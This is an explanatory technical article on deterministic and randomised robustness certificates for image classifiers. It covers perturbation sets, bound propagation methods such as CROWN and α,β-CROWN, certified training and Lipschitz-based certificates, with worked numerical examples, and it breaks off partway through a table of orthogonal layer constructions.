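# Deterministic and randomised certificates of robustness to adversarial inputs

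## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, assigns the same class to a particular input and every member of a stated set of altered versions of it. Machine learning researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. A deterministic certificate is certain to hold if its assumptions do, while a randomised certificate relies on random samples and has a small, chosen probability of being false.

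### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the images with these figures). The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

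Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many input values. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each of its n values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the increase can be large even when ε is tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, random changes typically shift the score by only ε·m·√n, about 388 times less for that image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

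A proof of robustness has to state which alterations it covers. The threat model sets out what the attacker knows and may change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of the field, reports that most work on certificates assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. The perturbation set B(x) contains every altered version of an input x that the threat model allows. It is usually a ball, meaning everything within a fixed distance ε of x, and most of the literature uses one of two ways of measuring this distance.

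The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball limits the changes in combination, so the more values the attacker changes, the less each can move. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate that a radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. In two dimensions the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball a disc. A radius means little unless the distance is named, because the same change can have very different sizes under the two distances. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072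 colour values each, moving every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Before certificates, researchers usually supported a defence by attacking it and reporting how many inputs survived, but surviving existing attacks proved a poor guide to surviving later ones. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% before *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine unproved defences from ICLR 2018. Seven of them worked by depriving attackers of usable gradients, the directions in which an attack searches. The researchers broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies of 9% or less when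 each defence was used on its own, and broke the seventh partially. Adversarial training, an unproved defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, held up better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence. A certificate is meant to show this for a stated set of alterations.

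### The formal statement

Write F(x) for the class that a model predicts on input x. A certificate for x over the perturbation set B(x) is a proof of the statement

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x).

The statement applies to every input in B(x), whatever attack method produced it, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. The margin at a point in B(x) is the score of the class predicted for x minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin in B(x) is above zero, the classifier predicts the same class throughout B(x) and the certificate holds. The certified radius of x is the largest distance for which a method can prove this. The distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class is at least the certified radius and may be much greater.

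The statement is only that the prediction is constant, and a constant prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which can be certified everywhere but is useless. They add that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, since the model may be stable around a wrong answer. Li and colleagues include the true class in their definition, which rules out such cases, but this is possible only where the true class is known, as on a labelled test set.

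A system in use sees each input only as it arrives, possibly after an attacker has altered it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains what a certificate means for such a system. Suppose the system certifies the arriving input at radius r, and the attacker moved the clean original by at most r. Then the original lies inside the ball of radius r around the arriving input, so both have the same predicted class and the alteration did not change the prediction. The certificate does not show whether the input was altered or whether the prediction is correct. The argument also does not apply if the attacker moved the input further than r, which is how a certified adversarial example can arise.

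### Soundness and completeness

A certifier is a procedure that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the perturbation set, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A certificate is worth having only if the certifier is sound. Completeness is useful but not essential, and it takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows.

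Many certifiers therefore compute a provable lower bound on the smallest margin in B(x), which takes less computation than finding the margin itself. If the bound is positive, the input is certified. But suppose the smallest margin is 0.3 and the bound is −0.2. The certifier cannot issue a certificate because the bound does not rule out a negative margin, even though the input is safe throughout B(x). *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, accordingly describes completeness as the property that prevents false alarms.

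"Not certified" thus covers two situations: the input is vulnerable, or the method was too weak or too slow to prove that it is not. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give an example of the second. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network still classified 41.99% of the test images correctly. A complete verifier, which is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time, proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and some of them may well have been vulnerable. Even so, the near-zero certified score does not show that attackers can defeat the network on nearly every image.

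### Three forms of guarantee

The statement above is the strongest form of certificate. Researchers also use the term for two weaker forms, which differ in where probability enters the claim.

| Form | What holds | What the probability is taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | If the certifier approves x, then F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x). | No probability enters. |
| Randomised | If some x′ in B(x) has a different predicted class from x, the certifier approves x with probability at most α. | The certifier's own random samples. |
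| Marginal | Whichever x′ in B(x) the attacker sends, the probability that the certifier approves it although its class differs from that of x is at most a chosen rate. | Future clean inputs, the data used to tune the certifier, and its internal randomness. |

Deterministic certificates usually come from calculations on the network itself. Randomised certificates come mainly from randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. These certificates apply to the majority-vote model, not to the original model. Cohen and colleagues ran their certifier with α = 0.001, so for each input it had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the prediction could change.

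The 0.1% refers to the chance that an unlucky draw of noisy copies leads the certifier to issue a false certificate. It does not mean that one alteration in a thousand succeeds, and it does not assume that the attacker picks alterations at random. As long as the draw was representative, no alteration in the set changes the prediction, however the attacker chooses it. If the certificate is false, an attacker who finds an alteration that changes the prediction may be able to exploit it reliably.

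The parameter α also does not bound the share of issued certificates that are false. If a certifier with α = 0.001 were run on 10,000 inputs that were all vulnerable, it would wrongly certify up to ten of them on average, and every certificate it issued would be false.

Some methods do treat the alteration as random, and the similar vocabulary can cause confusion. *PROVEN* (2018) computes certificates that hold with, for example, 99.99% probability when the changes to the input's coordinates are independent random variables. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines "probabilistic robustness" as requiring only that the share of adversarial examples among uniformly drawn neighbours stays below some tolerance. Both criteria are reasonable for accidental noise but much weaker for deliberate attacks, as an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits illustrates. An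 ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size barely changed the error rate, giving 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

The marginal form still assumes a worst-case attacker but guarantees nothing about individual inputs. At a rate of 5%, at most fifty of every thousand inputs, on average, are approved even though an attacker has changed their class. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who propose such a guarantee to save computing time, state that it does not hold separately for any particular input, class or subpopulation, so all fifty could be pictures of the same kind of object. They also call their rate α, but it measures something different from the α of randomised smoothing.

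### Three accuracies and their order

Researchers usually report robustness as a percentage of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every alteration in the perturbation set. Researchers want to know true robust accuracy, but they cannot compute it by exhaustive checking for models of realistic size. Mu and Lim put the number of allowed alterations of even a small greyscale digit at more than 10^200. Researchers therefore use two other numbers to bound it from below and above.

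Certified accuracy counts the inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier approves at the stated radius. If the certifier is sound, each of these inputs also belongs to the truly robust ones, so their share cannot be larger. Empirical robust accuracy counts the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. An attack cannot find an adversarial example where none exists, so every truly robust input survives and is in this count too. For the same model, test set and perturbation set, therefore,

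certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Stronger attacks lower the measured accuracy under attack, and better certifiers raise the certified accuracy. The accuracy under attack depends a good deal on how long the attack runs. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that repeatedly changes an image in a direction that increases the network's loss, moving it back into the ball of allowed perturbations whenever it leaves. On an undefended network, the median image was misclassified after three steps. On defended networks, some images withstood thousands of steps before they were misclassified, so an evaluation that stopped earlier would have counted them as robust.

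The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow, or so wide that the two numbers are nearly useless. Melis and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as the one their verifier could not handle, with a method meant to make proofs easier. It scored 35.84% certified and 36.69% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. However, this training reduced clean accuracy to 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network. The first network's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 41.99%. It may well be the more robust of the two, but these results can't establish that, because a certified score is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and an empirical score is an upper bound.

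The first inequality assumes a sound certifier, and in practice it can fail through sampling error or faulty software. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because sampling error may make a few randomised certificates false. On 10,000 test images with α = 0.001, the expected excess from false certificates is at most ten images, or 0.1 percentage points, and they judge the difference negligible when α is small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that faults in earlier certifier programs could produce false certificates in ways an attacker can exploit, even though the programs used deterministic mathematics.

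A certified accuracy above the empirical accuracy would show that the certifier wrongly approves some inputs. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports empirical accuracies above the certified ones at every radius tested and takes this as a sign that the certification is correct. This result is consistent with correctness but is weaker evidence, because a certifier that wrongly approves a few inputs would usually produce it too.

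### One input at a time

The certificates defined above are local, meaning that each concerns one input and the set around it. The certified accuracy of 35.84% that Melis and colleagues report on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 consists of 3,584 separate proofs, one per image. None of them covers a new photograph, so the user has to run the certifier again to learn anything definite about it. The test score gives only a rough idea of how often the certifier will succeed on new photographs, and only if they resemble the test images.

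A useful image classifier cannot be stable at every input. Wherever two classes meet, inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have different classes. A model that never changed its answer between inputs within some distance ε of each other would have to give the same answer everywhere. The global guarantees that Cullen and colleagues describe avoid this problem by letting the model abstain. For any two inputs within ε of each other, either both receive the same class or the model abstains on at least one, so the classes are separated by a band of inputs on which it abstains.

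## Deterministic proof by bounding every layer

Bound propagation can prove that a network is robust at one input by limiting how far the network's internal values can move. It starts from the perturbation set, computes limits on the output of each layer in turn, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, it is a certificate of robustness, and the certificate is deterministic because the method involves no sampling.

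A typical network alternates between affine layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results, and activation functions, which act on each number separately. One of the most widely used activation functions is the ReLU, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It leaves y unchanged if y is positive throughout the perturbation set, and always outputs zero if y is negative throughout. The difficulty comes from "undecided" (or "unstable") neurons, whose y is positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat these neurons.

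### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = h1 − 1.5·h2

At the input (0.5, 0.4), h1 is 0.9, h2 is 0.1 and the margin is 0.75. If the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.2, the perturbation set is the square with x1 from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6. A certificate has to show that the margin stays above zero everywhere in the square.

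### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. In the example, x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.3, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.5. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range puts h1 between 0.5 and 1.3 and h2 between 0 and 0.5. The margin is smallest when h1 is at its lowest and h2 is at its highest, so it is at least 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove robustness.

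The bound is too loose because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The attacker must set x1 to 0.3 to lower h1 to 0.5, but to 0.7 to raise h2 to 0.5. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how the neurons' values depend on each other.

In a full-sized network, the same calculation runs on whole layers. If the inputs to an affine layer with weight matrix W and constants b have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They also bound the margin directly instead of bounding the two class scores separately and subtracting. This gives a tighter bound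 because terms common to both scores cancel.

### Linear relaxation

A better bound has to keep track of how the neurons depend on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which does this by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. For an undecided ReLU, whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l).

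For h2, l is −0.3 and u is 0.5. The slope is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so throughout the square

h2 ≤ 0.625(x1 − x2) + 0.1875.

The other neuron needs no approximation, because x1 + x2 is always positive and h1 simply equals it. Since h2 enters the margin with a minus sign, replacing it by something larger can only lower the result:

margin ≥ (x1 + x2) − 1.5·[0.625(x1 − x2) + 0.1875] = 0.0625·x1 + 1.9375·x2 − 0.28125.

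Both coefficients are positive, so the expression is smallest at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.125. The margin is therefore at least 0.125 everywhere in the square, and the input is certified.

The improvement over intervals comes from substituting before minimising. The x1 terms from h1 and h2 then appear in one expression and largely cancel, so the attacker can no longer use two values of x1 at once.

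In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is negative and with its lower line if the coefficient is positive. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line of an undecided ReLU, and the slope can differ between neurons. The lines depend on l and u, so the certifier must first compute these limits for the earlier layers.

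Minimising the final expression is easy because it is linear. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (here 0.525 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.125). For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector replaces the sum.

Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their certified radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that had to use the same slope for the lower and upper bounding lines. DeepPoly, developed around the same time, also carries one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron. A tool description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, likens DeepPoly to CROWN.

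### Splitting into cases

The 0.125 is still only a bound, because the upper line lies above h2 almost everywhere. The certifier can avoid the approximation by handling the two signs of x1 − x2 separately.

If x1 − x2 is negative or zero, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2. The smallest margin in this part of the square is 0.6, at (0.3, 0.3).

If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, h2 equals x1 − x2 and the margin is −0.5·x1 + 2.5·x2. Its smallest value is 0.15, at (0.7, 0.2).

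Every point of the square falls under at least one case, so the smallest margin is exactly 0.15. Repeating the three calculations with a general radius shows how much the input's certified radius depends on the method.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.2 | Radius at which the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.125 | about 0.236 |
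| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.15 (exact) | 0.25 |

### Complete verification

A complete verifier carries out this kind of case analysis on a network with many undecided neurons. One way is to hand the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four linear constraints then reproduce h = ReLU(y) exactly:

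h ≥ 0,  h ≥ y,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ y − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force h = y when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints. If a can also take fractional values between 0 and 1, the largest h the constraints allow lies on the line with slope u/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. Linear relaxation therefore amounts to letting neurons be partly on.

Gowal and colleagues checked their networks this way with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and allowed ten minutes per image. If time ran out, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable. Their verified error rates may therefore be too high but not too low. Complete search can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. On one handwritten "eight", 200 steps of a standard gradient attack from each of ten starting points failed to change a small network's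 answer, but complete search found an allowed alteration that made the network answer "two".

The other main approach, branch-and-bound, alternates between quick-to-compute bounds and splitting. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set and stops if that bound is positive. It also runs attacks, and an attack that finds a negative margin disproves robustness. If neither succeeds, the verifier splits the set into parts and treats each part the same way. It drops every part whose bound is positive, and the proof is complete when no parts are left.

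Splitting can make even the interval method succeed. In the example, cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 gives interval bounds of 0.05 for the left half of the square and −0.05 for the right half. Cutting the right half again at 0.6 gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.05. The three resulting rectangles cover the square and all have positive bounds, which proves the input robust using intervals alone. This works well when there are few input values, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2^3072 parts. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on whether an undecided neuron is on or off.

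### How α,β-CROWN works

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it finished first of thirteen tools. The Greek letters refer to two sets of numbers that the program adjusts to tighten its bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. The best slope for a neuron depends on the rest of the network, so the program searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops early, though it can be weak.

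The β values let the bound use the information gained from splitting. In the case x1 − x2 ≤ 0 of the example, the margin is x1 + x2. Its minimum over the whole square is 0.5, at the point (0.3, 0.2), which violates the condition of the case. Where the condition holds, adding β(x1 − x2) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so minimising the sum over the square still gives a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1 the sum becomes 2·x1, whose minimum over the square is 0.6, the exact answer for this case.

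The β values make verification faster because the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each part to account for the splitting conditions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the conditions instead enter the bound propagation itself, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once as one large matrix calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, gives a figure of tens of thousands when the program splits the input region. For smaller networks, the developers also combine α-CROWN bounds with mixed-integer programming, since tight limits l and u leave the solver fewer undecided neurons.

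### Why the running time can explode

With k undecided neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off, which is about a million for twenty neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Branch-and-bound usually avoids checking most of them, because a positive bound on one part settles every combination inside it, but in the worst case it avoids very few.

The number of undecided neurons depends on both the network and the radius. In the example, x1 − x2 stays non-negative at every radius up to 0.05, so both neurons are decided and a single pass of linear bounds is exact. Larger perturbation sets leave more neurons undecided and loosen the bounds, so each part is harder to settle.

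Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that complete verification is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) recounts. For robustness, this means that one can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also solve a large class of hard problems.

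One of those problems is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A ReLU network can encode it. Each input coordinate stands for a logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the perturbation set contains all values from 0 to 1. The network's output is a sum of terms. A condition such as "p or q or not r" contributes ReLU(r − p − q), which for 0/1 values is zero exactly when the condition holds. Each variable x also contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. No term is negative, so the output reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and together they satisfy every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this output stays above zero would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too.

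The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues found that commercial solvers can handle moderately sized networks. But Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, could take several hours for one input to a network with 300 neurons. Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

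### Training networks to suit the proof

Bounds are usually weak on networks that were not trained for certification. In the example, the true margin ranges from 0.15 to 1.2, but intervals give −0.25 to 1.3, so one hidden layer has already made the range about 50% wider. In a deep network, each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the previous layer and inflates them further. Adversarial training makes attacks fail, but it does not train the network to have tight bounds.

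Certified training puts the bounds into the training objective. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues compute interval bounds and form a set of worst-case scores, in which the true class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They then train the network to classify correctly even with these scores, minimising

κ·(loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case scores).

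They start with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower it to 1/2 while increasing the radius from zero to its target. Training tends to be unstable without such a schedule. The resulting networks have much tighter interval bounds because their weights have adapted to the method of proof. Gowal and colleagues note that, according to several earlier studies, a network trained on one kind of bound is easy to verify only with that kind.

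This adaptation is also a plausible cause of the loss in clean accuracy. Suppose training can adjust the weight of 1.5 in the example, and call it w. The interval bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.5·w, which is positive only if w is below 1, but the network is robust at this input for any w below 1.8. Training on interval bounds therefore rules out the weights from 1 to 1.8, one of which might fit the data better. In a large network, such restrictions apply to millions of weights at once.

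In practice, the loosest bounds have worked best as training objectives, even though tighter bounds rule out fewer safe networks. Melis and colleagues state that interval bound propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, that tighter bounds produce losses that are harder to optimise.

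### Mixing attacks with bounds

Current methods reduce the cost in clean accuracy by training partly on attacks. The loss that matters is the worst one over the perturbation set, which is too expensive to compute. An attack gives a loss that is at most this large, since the attack may miss the worst alteration, and interval bounds give a loss that is at least this large. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, uses a weighted average of the two:

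(1 − c)·(loss on an attacked image) + c·(loss on the worst-case scores).

At each training step, the program attacks the image, computes interval bounds over the whole perturbation set, combines the two resulting losses using a coefficient c, and updates the weights. Setting c to 0 gives adversarial training, which produces networks that are accurate but hard to verify, while setting it to 1 trains on the bounds alone. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier tries to certify the images for which faster bounding methods were inconclusive.

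The best value of c depends on how much the verifier can prove later. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromises with c between 0.001 and 0.01. A small contribution from the bounds was enough to make branch-and-bound effective. At 8/255, where branch-and-bound is less effective, the best value was around 0.5. Clean accuracy fell steadily as c rose.

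De Palma and colleagues found that the networks with the best compromise between accuracy and provability were not necessarily those whose training loss came closest to the true worst-case loss, which they estimated with long branch-and-bound runs. Earlier researchers had assumed that the training loss should approximate the worst-case loss as closely as possible. The finding suggests that the averaged loss works because c makes it easy to adjust the balance between accuracy and provability, and much less because the average is a good estimate of the worst-case loss.

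SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds only over a small box around an attacked image. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR and MTL-IBP automatically and found that SABR generally gave higher clean accuracy at small radii, while MTL-IBP gave slightly stronger certificates. Neither method removes the trade-off. In their experiments, one MTL-IBP network for radius 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 79.87%, while one with the same architecture for radius 8/255 had 54.18%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned on the test images, as is customary in the field.

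### What the proofs assume

Bound propagation uses every weight of the network, so it requires full access to the model. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot produce such a proof. The certificate also holds only for the exact weights it was computed on, so further training invalidates it.

The certifier must have a sound bounding rule for every operation in the network. Cullen and colleagues describe this as a severe restriction until very recently, when work began to support more than ReLU networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN now report support for convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, residual connections, transformers, and functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Having a rule for a layer does not guarantee a useful bound, because the losses still accumulate with depth.

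The perturbation set needs a mathematical description that the certifier can compute with. Balls and boxes are standard, and the competition's file format also allows combinations of several boxes and other constraints. The set of all changes that a person would overlook has no such description, so a certifier can only handle a substitute that does.

The proofs also usually treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Ladner and colleagues point out that a running network's output may differ from the result in real arithmetic that many verification algorithms assume. The difference matters mainly when the margin is close to zero.

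### What success and failure establish

If these assumptions hold, a positive bound covers every input in the perturbation set without the need to check each one individually. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 altered versions.

A proof may fail only because its bounds are loose, as the example network shows. At radius 0.24 the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.03, but intervals give a lower bound on this margin of −0.45 and linear relaxation gives −0.015. At radius 0.26 the network is vulnerable, since the input (0.76, 0.14) has a margin of −0.03. Linear relaxation gives a negative bound at both radii, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, whereas a complete verifier can if it finishes.

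On real networks, loose bounds can cause a large share of the failures to certify an image. De Palma and colleagues used branch-and-bound to certify 63.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255 for their MTL-IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues list 51.35% for the same network with incomplete verification, which therefore failed on nearly 12% of the test images even though they were provably robust. At 8/255, where training had relied much more on the bounds, the figures were 35.44% and 34.64%, so branch-and-bound added less than one percentage point.

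## Deterministic proof from a limit on the network's sensitivity

A Lipschitz certificate relies on one number for the whole network, which limits how fast the class scores can change as the input changes. Dividing the margin at an input by a multiple of this number gives a certified radius. Bound propagation, by contrast, has to compute new limits for every input.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

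Write f(x) for the vector of class scores on input x, and ‖·‖ for straight-line length. The number K is a valid bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K·‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r, so that the score vector moves by at most K·r. If the winning score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, the gap between them shrinks by a + b. Since a² + b² is at most (K·r)², the sum a + b is largest when a and b both equal K·r/√2, and it is then √2·K·r. No rival can catch up while this is smaller than the margin, so the prediction is constant within

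margin/(√2·K).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound and uses it to certify image classifiers. If the top two scores are 1.2 and 0.5 and K = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

A margin indicates robustness only relative to K, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and K by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

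The same reasoning works for ℓ∞ distance, with 2K in place of √2·K, but Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, found that the usual way of bounding K is loose for ℓ∞. The results below all concern ℓ2, for which a common test radius is 36/255. That radius lets the attacker move every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.65 of a brightness step, so certified accuracies at this radius are not comparable with those for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

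### Multiplying the layer constants

Each layer can stretch a change by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the product of the layer constants is a valid K for the network. The constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1 because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

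For the two-neuron network of the previous section, the product happens to be exact. The first layer multiplies the length of every vector by √2, and the weights 1 and −1.5 that form the margin have length √3.25, so the product is √6.5, about 2.55. This product directly bounds how fast the margin can change, so the extra factor of √2 is not needed. At the input (0.5, 0.4) the margin is 0.75, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.75/2.55, about 0.294, which is also the distance to the nearest point with a margin of zero.

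The product of the layers' constants is usually much too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by the maximum amount. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what it could be, and further layers can widen the gap.

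Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was 39.9 times the true constant for an ordinarily trained network, whose median certified radius was only 0.012. They then added √2·c·K to the score of every wrong class before computing the training loss, so that the network had to achieve a certified radius of about c to do well. The overestimate fell to a factor of 1.42, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Both factors may be somewhat too high, because the researchers estimated the true constant from the steepest slope they could find.

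The proof also requires correct spectral norms. Many programs compute them with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the rate of growth settles. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes K too small and every certified radius too large.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I and preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. For a chain of such layers, the product of the layers' constants and the chain's true constant are both 1, so the bound is tight. Similarly, the example network's bound was exact because its first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix.

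Activation functions can make the bound loose again. A ReLU removes any change to a neuron that is off, so the network may be much less sensitive than K allows. Leino and colleagues got substantially better results than with ReLU by using MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and so reorders them without removing changes.

Ordinary training steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal, so most designs train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. Brau and colleagues list the main formulas for doing this, four of which appear below. In the first two, A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign).

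| Construction | Weight matrix | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| Skew-symmetric exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete; programs cut it short |
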